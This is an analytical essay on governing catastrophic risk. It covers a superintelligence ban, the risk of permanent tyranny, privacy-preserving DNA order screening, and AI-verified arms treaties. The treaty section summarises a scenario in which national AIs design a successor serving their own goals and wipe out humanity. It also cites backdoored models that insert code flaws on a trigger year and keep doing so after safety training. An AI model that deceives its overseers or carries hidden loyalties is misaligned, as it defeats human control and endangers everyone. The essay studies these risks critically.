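The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 133,000 people have signed, according to Rost. The statement doesn't mention enforcers, but under such a ban, anyone who wanted to build a superintelligent one would first have to meet both conditions.

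The public condition seems right in principle, but it doesn't specify which public, how strong the support must be, or what happens if support later falls. The institute also released a poll of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His conclusion goes beyond the poll because it counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including any who were unsure, as an opponent of the race.

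AI could also make public agreement much less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that can talk almost any person or group into almost anything. If one existed, a vote in favour of an enforcer might show only that the enforcer's supporters had used it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if people had a qualified AI adviser to protect them. This would help if the adviser were independent, but the same developer might have built both the adviser and the super-persuader. It would be safer to hold the vote before anyone had a super-persuader, though people would then know less about what they were voting for.

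### The risk of a tyranny that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that uniting the world against catastrophe could create a worse one. In his view, twentieth-century totalitarian states failed to last because later leaders, such as Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Poor performance was not the cause, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved. Officials could also see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and a regime that cut itself off from those countries would eventually fall behind them.

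A totalitarian world government could stagnate without endangering its rule. It would have no freer neighbours to embarrass it or, as Bostrom warned about singletons, to overtake it or take in its people.

Caplan thinks totalitarian states were already very stable while their leaders stayed committed, and that better surveillance would do little to find the main threat, secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worries less about surveillance than about technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters or medicine that keeps a dictator alive. He probably underestimates modern surveillance, since an AI that had read an official's messages for twenty years might identify his doubts quite well without a brain scan.

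A superintelligent enforcer could also solve the succession problem more completely than anything Caplan discusses, because it would not have to age or hand over power. If it served a tyrant, or became one, both weaknesses he identifies would disappear. Rost's third condition, which leaves countries in charge of everything outside the mandate, would preserve some protection, because people could still compare different societies and move between them as long as the enforcer stayed within its limits.

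Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and they concern governments run by humans. They also count some tyrannies that would eventually end. But if 25% were the right figure for q in the break-even test, an enforcer that removed a risk of 1% per century would have to last 29 centuries to be worth it.

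In correspondence, Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might turn totalitarian later. He also doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world, because modern communications would spread the secret too quickly. This argument is weaker if the breakthrough depends on huge data centres, which rivals cannot copy as easily as an idea.

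The main reply to Caplan is that preventing extinction may justify an authority that falls short of every ideal of legitimacy. Caplan accepts this, writing that a small chance of totalitarianism would be "the lesser evil" if only drastic measures could save humanity, but he doesn't think the world is in that position. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the volume that gave him pause. Someone who shares Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 will weigh the same dangers very differently.

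No option has everyone's consent. Building an enforcer exposes people to the risk of tyranny, and leaving dangerous technology unpoliced exposes them to the risk of extinction, in both cases without asking all of them. So the lack of unanimous consent can't by itself rule out an enforcer.

This argument supports only as much power as the danger requires. It doesn't justify an enforcer where treaties or better defences would work nearly as well, or a permanent mandate where a temporary one would be enough. It also depends on somebody judging the danger correctly. Caplan points out that few past problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that radical movements have often claimed that only great sacrifices could avert disaster. If a developer or government declares an emergency and offers its own superintelligence as the answer, outsiders should be able to examine the evidence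 before the superintelligence takes power, because they may not be able to remove it afterwards.

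## Privacy-preserving detection and the screening of DNA orders

People might trust an enforcer more if it could detect dangerous activity while learning almost nothing else. The market for synthetic DNA is a good place to test this idea, because software already checks many orders for dangerous sequences and can do so without showing the screener what the customer is buying.

### What customers order

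DNA stores information as a string of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. A biologist who needs a particular gene uploads its sequence to a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, among other things. They measure its length in base pairs, because each unit pairs with one on the opposite strand.

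DNA synthesis can also produce the genes of a virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces efforts to prevent misuse back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA for more than $10 per base pair. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, while the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands. The sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, so the DNA is one of the few things someone with those skills still has to get from somebody else.

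Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. They compare orders with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Hazard lists have mostly named organisms, though a sequence's danger depends on what it does. Guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommended expanding screening to all sequences known to make an organism harmful. EBRC (2025), a research consortium, asked for the official definition of which sequences to screen for to move in that direction within 18 months.

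Screening DNA orders creates two secrecy problems. A customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and the hazard list may itself be dangerous, because an attacker who saw an entry for a little-known threat would learn what to make. In an ordinary database check, one side has to show its information to the other.

### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, avoids this. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), a study by outside researchers, calls it the first fully privacy-preserving screening system that can also prove cryptographically that a check took place.

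An obvious way to compare two secrets is to use a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a scrambled code and is practically impossible to run backwards. If the provider and the hazard database scrambled their sequences in the same way, identical sequences would give identical codes. But SecureDNA compares short pieces of DNA, and either side could scramble millions of likely pieces and look for the other side's codes among the results. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key that neither side holds. The exchange that Baum and colleagues describe has six steps:

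1. The provider's software cuts the order into overlapping pieces of 30 or 42 base pairs. It also translates the DNA into protein and cuts that into pieces of 20 amino acids, the units of a protein.
2. The software turns each piece into a number and disguises it with a random value that only the provider knows.
3. Separate computers called key servers apply the secret key to the disguised numbers and send back the results.
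4. The provider removes its random value. This leaves a keyed code for each piece, although the provider has never seen the key.
5. The provider sends the codes to the database, which holds codes for hazardous pieces made earlier with the same key, and the database looks for exact matches.
6. The database accepts the order, raises an alert or denies it. It also returns a signed and dated certificate showing how many pieces it checked against which version of the list.

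An example with small numbers shows why the disguise works. Suppose a piece of DNA corresponds to the number 2, the provider's random value is 3 and the secret key is 5. The provider raises 2 to the power of 3 and sends the result, 8, to the key servers. They raise 8 to the power of 5 and return 32,768. The provider takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2 to the power of 5. The key servers saw only the 8, and the provider never saw the key. Anyone could guess secrets this small, but a real system uses enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that makes guessing impractical.

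Anyone who stole the key could test guesses about the orders and the hazard list, so no server holds the whole key. In one arrangement, five servers each hold a share, and any three can do the calculation together, but two learn nothing about the key. The servers replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements. They also limit how many pieces of sequence a provider can check, which stops it from reconstructing the hazard list by submitting huge numbers of guesses.

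SecureDNA still reveals to the database the length of each order, any hazard it matches, and possibly that two customers' orders have a piece in common. A company also has to know the sequence it is making, so SecureDNA can protect the customer's privacy only from others. Laboratories with a benchtop synthesizer, which prints DNA on site, gain the most privacy because no outsider needs to read the sequence. The design allows scientists to add secret hazards that even the database's operators cannot read, but when Baum and colleagues wrote, every entry was already public.

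### Speed, coverage and false alarms

The prototype could check 10 billion base pairs a year and cost about $8,000 a year to run. It screened a typical order faster than most web pages load. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware for the key servers and database could handle all the world's DNA synthesis for five years. By comparison, using AI to analyse video of everyone's waking hours would cost trillions of dollars a year at 2025 prices.

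The hazard list covers the toxins and pathogens on the main American, European and Chinese export-control lists, and all known viruses that can make people ill. Baum and colleagues ran the screening system on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA that providers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 96% of the sequences matched nothing. The system flagged 0.91% of genes and would have denied 0.41%. Every denied gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one, so none of the denials was a random false alarm.

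These results are impressive, but the false-alarm count includes only harmless sequences that the software mistook for dangerous ones. The software can recognise a dangerous virus, but it can't determine whether the customer is a vaccine developer or a terrorist. The customers were presumably almost all legitimate, so if the aim was to find attackers, nearly every denial was a false alarm.

SecureDNA uses permits to let approved laboratories order dangerous sequences. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine could ask its biosafety officer to approve work on dangerous strains of avian influenza. If approved, it would receive a digital token that lets its members order sequences from those strains and no others. Baum and colleagues expect fewer than 100 initial denials a day worldwide, which people could review one by one.

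The tests provide less evidence about missed hazards. The system recognised sequences from every species on the American and European control lists and on that of the Australia Group (several dozen countries that share export rules), but known sequences are easy to recognise.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim of such systems. Structured transparency means designing information flows so that an overseer learns only the answer to an agreed question. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

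Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Someone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, so a person who shows a driving licence to prove her age reveals everything else printed on it. Finally, an overseer appointed to prevent misuse can misuse what he sees, so somebody has to oversee him too.

They divide structured transparency into five components, each of which has a counterpart in DNA screening:

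| Component | What it means | In SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The key servers and database handle only disguised pieces |
| Output privacy | The answer does not let anyone work out the hidden information | Short answers and limits on queries protect the hazard list |
| Input verification | The recipient can confirm where information came from | Certificates identify each provider or machine, and tokens prove a laboratory's permission |
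| Output verification | The recipient can confirm that the processing followed the rules | The signed certificate records the check and the version of the list |
| Flow governance | Only the agreed authorities can change who learns what | Several servers share the key, and a chain of biosafety authorities issues permits |

SecureDNA is strongest on input privacy. Its input verification has a serious gap, because a company can submit one sequence and make another unless its machines are locked to the screening software. The certificate also shows only that a check took place, not whether the screening list was any good.

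In the paper, Ben Garfinkel and his colleagues use this framework to argue that the trade-off between privacy and security is less fundamental than it often appears. Much of the loss of privacy comes from crude methods that reveal a great deal in order to answer one question. With better technology, a society could get the same security while giving up less privacy, or more security while giving up the same amount. SecureDNA supports this argument because it checks a customer's design without exposing it.

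The argument for privacy-preserving detection is most convincing when the question is precise. A computer can check whether an order contains part of a listed virus by comparing DNA sequences. To tell whether someone is planning mass murder, a system might have to combine several months of their messages, purchases and movements. Cryptography could hide this data from human officials, but the system would still have to process almost everything the person did.

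Trask and colleagues acknowledge that privacy tools can also reduce accountability. If nobody can read the hazard list, it is hard to tell whether an official has added a rival company's vaccine to it. Apple faced a similar objection in 2021, when it planned to check customers' photographs against a hidden list of child abuse images. Critics pointed out that governments could demand that Apple add other images, and Apple later dropped the plan. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that the same tools could let small organisations audit information they cannot see. An auditor might confirm that three independent laboratories had approved every entry. This would help against a single corrupt official, but not if all three laboratories answered to the same government.

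### Proteins that AI has redesigned

A list of known hazards is less useful if someone can change a sequence while keeping its harmful function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA companies to test whether sequences altered this way by AI could evade screening. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer. Thousands passed the screening software then in use.

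The developers then updated the software, and in a second trial it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The update improved detection, but it is hard to judge by how much, because the thousands of sequences that passed at first came from all the variants, while the 97% covers only the most dangerous. The researchers also relied on predictions of how the proteins would behave, so some of the sequences the software missed might have been harmless.

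Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the companies installed the fixes before the study appeared, which is how this kind of research should work. But screening needs constant updates, and an update can cover only hazards that somebody has thought of. Predicting future proteins of concern is a significant challenge, according to an expert comment that the Science Media Centre published on the study. Baum and colleagues also expect AI protein design to weaken screening gradually.

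One proposal is to keep encrypted records of past DNA orders, which trusted parties could unlock after an attack and compare with the new hazard. This might deter people who fear punishment, but it would identify an attacker only after the attack.

### Who has to screen

As of November 2026, US law did not require every DNA provider to screen its orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a mix of federal law, guidance and self-regulation, in which the main rules with enforceable penalties cover only certain listed pathogens and toxins.

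A stricter White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the hazard list. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

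A company with no federally funded customers can ignore the federal screening policy. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut those that screen. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that it may not get.

Two bills in Congress would extend the requirement to private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Fines could reach $750,000 for an organisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The burden would fall mainly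 on DNA companies rather than AI companies, but major American DNA companies also support a law for the whole US market.

Other countries are moving slowly too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. The EU's planned Biotech Act was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee discussed it in October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies could sell in the United States only if they screened their orders. This seems plausible for companies that want American customers. But China has about 34% of the world's DNA providers, by the count in ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and some of them may not need the American market.

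Benchtop synthesizers are harder to control, and some cost less than $50,000. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's warning that the rule covers only new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older ones. SecureDNA can check pieces of 30 units, but Kevin Esvelt, who helped to design it, objects in the same article that the policy does not cover pieces shorter than 50.

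*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work, hopes to achieve by 2030. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies to the companies that screen, a buyer who picked a company at random would meet effective screening about 72% of the time. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which companies might let an order through, because an attacker would not pick at random. Meeting these targets would leave screening far short of the 99.99% reliability that existential security might need, though an attacker who got the DNA would still have much difficult laboratory work to do.

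### Which dangers have a checkpoint

An order for DNA is a good checkpoint because the attacker needs something from a supplier, and software can often recognise the dangerous item without knowing why he wants it. Few other dangers have both features:

| Danger | Possible checkpoint | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Virus made from synthetic DNA | Orders and new benchtop machines | Unscreened suppliers, older machines, unknown hazards |
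| Natural pathogen | Laboratories that hold listed samples | Samples from the wild, theft, smuggling |
| Nuclear weapon | Uranium and plutonium | States that refuse inspection |
| Mirror bacteria | Suppliers of long mirror-image molecules | More suppliers if mirror drugs succeed |
| Training a leading AI model | Advanced chips and large data centres | Better algorithms, which need fewer chips |
| Use of a stolen AI model | Perhaps large computing providers | Thieves can run copies elsewhere |
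| Bomb made of household goods | None | The materials are everywhere |

Mirror bacteria may be the easiest case, because a supplier could recognise an order for a long mirror-image molecule without reading its sequence. Natural pathogens are much harder to screen for. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that US officials have found dangerous biological shipments more by luck than by design, and DNA screening does not detect a sample that already exists. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Monrad and colleagues accept that synthesis screening may become less reliable than they had hoped, and are now looking at contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens as further checkpoints.

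States are a separate problem because a government with a secret weapons programme can build its own synthesizers and exempt them from screening. Detecting the programme would require inspectors the government could not turn away.

There is a strong case for screening DNA orders to guard against attacks by individuals and small groups. Screening is cheap, delays few researchers and requires neither a superintelligence nor wearable cameras. It also weakens Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance where that argument looks most urgent, since engineered pathogens are the most likely way for a few people to kill billions. But screening gives no protection against his hypothetical "easy nukes". To stop those, an enforcer would have to watch people instead of purchases. Better cryptography could limit what the enforcer revealed about them, but the enforcer would still have to examine just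 as much of their lives.

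## Treaties verified and arbitrated by AI

Treaties are the usual way to limit a government's own weapons programme, but no court or police force can make a great power keep one. Some writers on AI hope that advanced systems could fill this gap by checking compliance without exposing military secrets, ruling on disputes, or making promises very hard to break. Any of these roles would require less power than a guardian's, and might be enough if the main obstacle is that states can't trust one another.

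### Why states with a common interest fail to agree

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the war. The stronger state can expect 50 from fighting and the weaker 30. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off.

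Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever miss such deals. He thinks the lack of a government above them is only a partial answer. It explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why it would choose a costly war over a better bargain.

He finds two convincing explanations. The first is that states know things about their own weapons and resolve that their rivals don't, and they can often get better terms by misrepresenting them. Rivals therefore have reason to doubt a state's claim to be strong, and the state may have to risk a war to prove it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain would benefit both sides now but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that several kinds of war, including preventive war, share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

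AI could cause such a shift. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A has an 80% chance of winning a war today, which would settle the dispute for both years but leave each side 10 worse off. A can expect 150 from attacking now, and B can expect 30. Both would prefer a deal that gives A 100 this year and 60 next year, with the other 40 going to B. But B is about to finish a military AI that will cut A's chance of winning to 20%. Next year B could expect 70 from fighting, so it would not settle for 40. A can therefore count on at most 100 now and 30 later, which is less than the 150 it expects from war, so it attacks.

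*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's account to AI, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that private information would also be a serious problem. AI is harder to count than missiles, tests of its abilities are imprecise, and a state may not know that hackers have compromised its forces, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. But Rendall et al. also say that advanced AI might help monitor arms control and let states make binding commitments.

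### When a state will keep its word

In the simplest model, a state complies with a treaty if its gain from cheating, g, is less than the chance of detection, d, times the penalty, p:

g < d × p.

If a state would gain 10 from breaking a treaty and the penalty is 30, the chance of detection must be more than one third to deter it. If the gain is 100, no detection rate is high enough, because even a state that is certain to be caught loses only 30. The treaty's members then have to raise the penalty above 100 or block the violation before it brings any gain.

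If inspectors detect cheating early enough for others to block it, a state that is caught incurs the penalty and gains nothing. If d is the probability of detection, g is the gain from undetected cheating and p is the penalty, the state complies when (1−d) × g < d × p, which means that d must be greater than g/(g+p).

| Gain from cheating (penalty 30) | Detection needed if others only punish | Detection needed if others also block |
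|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 25% |
| 100 | Impossible | 77% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | 97% |

False alarms weaken a treaty because a state that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. If 10% of innocent states are wrongly punished, the detection rate in the 33% case has to rise to 43%.

A treaty on superintelligence would probably have to rely on blocking violations, since nobody could penalize a state that had already gained control of everyone else. How much a state would gain by breaking the treaty is disputed. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a state that secretly built one would still have to fear retaliation.

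Leaders' beliefs about what they would gain by secretly building a superintelligence matter as much as the actual gain. They have little reason to build one in secret if they expect it to escape human control, but much more if they suspect that a rival is already building one. Verification could remove that suspicion.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

In 1946, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets to bomb. An AI inspector might avoid this problem. Two states could build a sealed computer and load it with a model that both had examined. The inspected state would give the model access to records, code and sensors, and the model would output only "compliant" or "violation" in response to an agreed question. The computer would then erase everything else.

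*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, discusses ways to do parts of this, including joint checks of hardware and code and forms of confidential computing that outsiders can verify. It also raises the question of how certain a verifier has to be. Under the compliance condition, that depends partly on how much a state could gain by cheating and how much it would lose if caught.

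A precedent without AI dates from 1996 to 2002, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. Inspectors would learn whether the container held enough plutonium, but not the design of the weapon part inside. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. The weapon's owner had to be sure that the device leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged it.

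Random selection helps guard against rigged hardware. If the owner supplies ten identical devices, the inspectors can choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. An owner who rigged only one would have a 90% chance of being caught, and one who rigged all ten would almost certainly be caught, provided that the inspectors could recognise the fault.

Even short answers can together reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one location among a million, so the treaty would have to limit how many questions the inspectors could ask as well as which ones. The AI could also judge only what it was shown. A sealed computer at one of Iraq's declared sites would have missed the country's secret enrichment programme, as the inspectors did.

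A one-word verdict may also be too little to act on. The accused state would deny the charge, and its accusers would have no evidence to show their own public or allies. Few governments would risk a war on that verdict alone. A better design would let a verdict trigger a limited visit by human inspectors, though that would reveal some of the information the AI was supposed to protect.

### An enforcer that rivals build together

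A more ambitious idea is for rivals to create an AI together and let it enforce their agreement. The best-known example is in *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty. Both countries agree to replace their systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which runs on new tamper-evident chips.

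This solves the commitment problem only on paper. Neither government would still have an AI of its own with which to break the treaty later, but the two national AIs had never shared their governments' goals. They designed Consensus-1 as a compromise between their own goals, so the treaty binds the two AIs rather than the two countries. In this ending, humanity is wiped out with a biological weapon.

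In the other ending, the American project slows down to work on safety, and diplomats discuss a deal in December 2027. They consider a pause, a merged research project and an international inspectorate. They choose none of these, because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced the technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so neither ending is evidence of what would happen, but it does show how much depends on who checks the shared system. A government trying to inspect a superintelligence would want help from its most capable AI, which might have helped design that superintelligence.

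Even if both countries knew how to align an AI, each would have to prove to the other that it had not added a hidden loyalty. They could agree on the training data and code, watch the training together, and rerun random parts to confirm that nobody had departed from the plan. This would make sabotage during training difficult, but it wouldn't help much if one side had slipped something into the data that the other failed to recognise. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

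The handover would be dangerous too, because a state that gave up its own AI first would be at the other's mercy. The usual remedy is to make the exchange in small steps. If cheating on the whole exchange would gain a state 100, dividing it into 50 equal steps cuts the gain from cheating on any one step to about 2, which is small enough to meet the compliance condition easily. This works only if power changes gradually. If a certain number of chips were enough to win, cheating on the step that crossed that number would still gain a state nearly 100.

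### Checking what AI chips are doing

Nobody can yet verify a treaty on AI, but some of the necessary tools exist. A chip's location is probably the easiest thing to check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the server times the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays. Location checks could expose smuggled chips, but they don't reveal what the chips are being used for.

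To check how a data centre used its chips, inspectors need a record of the work. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that data centres save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them and see whether the results matched. If 5% of the intervals had false records, checking 50 would give a 92% chance of catching at least one. But this method doesn't cover chips that the inspectors don't know exist.

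*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is the fullest plan for putting such parts together. It comes from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries. The plan has no single world regulator. Each state regulates its own companies and checks the other's, as Kokotajlo explains in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox.

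Plan A relies on states declaring about 99% of the world's AI computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, the undeclared 1% would be 200,000. MIRI's draft agreement would cap a training run at 10²⁴ operations, which those chips could complete in under three hours, running together at half speed. So 99% coverage can't enforce a limit that low by itself. But it could still leave a secret project far behind the declared ones, which might discourage cheating if the other side could respond by speeding up.

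*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, says that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop and that the plan assumes nobody could build untrackable computing power for ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this is far too optimistic. He reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as "not started or not on track". Yet the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

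Friedman also points out that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the rules of evidence, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. He says that Plan A treats Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, as a side issue. These are serious objections to the timetable, but weaker objections to starting with the largest data centres, whose size and power use make them hard to hide. An agreement that started there could catch the biggest violations while engineers worked on the rest, but it would do little about a secret project that needed only a few thousand chips.

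### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than any of these plans propose. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's statement calls the talks an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both sides to discuss the danger of losing control of advanced models, but had not expected a treaty.

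Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to take their AI dialogue forward in Shenzhen, where the leaders met for a further summit on 19 November.

At that meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

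Bessent described the most specific commitment the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But nobody has explained how either side would check that the other complies. Even an inspector in the command room would find it hard to tell an officer who weighed the AI's advice from one who approved everything it proposed.

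An incident channel helps with the problem of private information, since a prompt warning could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't address the commitment problem, because neither side has accepted inspections or penalties. Both still see AI as a contest. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", which implies that g in the compliance condition is enormous.

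Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy as it tried to build its own. This could slow Chinese AI for some years, but it also makes verification harder. American companies can't put tracking features into chips they don't make, so a later treaty would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

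### Ruling against the strongest party

An arbiter can rule that a country has broken a treaty without having the power to enforce the ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. An AI arbiter that both parties had approved in advance would be harder to dismiss as biased, but it would also be unable to make the losing party comply.

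States could give each other the means to punish violations in advance. For example, they might agree to use only chips that stop working unless both sides renew a licence every month. A violator would lose its computing power without anybody having to fight. But this would also let either government threaten to shut down the other's hospitals and banks during an unrelated quarrel. And the threat of a shutdown would no longer deter a state once it could make enough unlicensed chips.

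Countries could arbitrate disputes without a singleton by each giving the same evidence to its own AI, with the treaty requiring action only if the AIs agreed. An AI that lied for its government could then block a true accusation, but could not get a false one accepted. This works roughly like a veto, and has the same drawback that the accused can always escape. If one AI's accusation were enough, the danger would be false charges. Requiring a majority of five AIs from different countries would be a reasonable compromise, though few countries can build a leading system, so some would be using an American or Chinese one.

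National AIs can also check one another only if they are about equally capable. If one fell far behind, it might miss a deception that the others could detect, and its government would have to rely on the other AIs' findings. This kind of arbitration would therefore be least reliable when one country's AI suddenly improved, which is also when the commitment problem would be worst.

### Agreements that last for millions of years

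If states overcame all this and created an enforcer they trusted, the arrangement could last almost indefinitely, as *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues. They claim that human-level AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without any loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, very little inside the world could end it.

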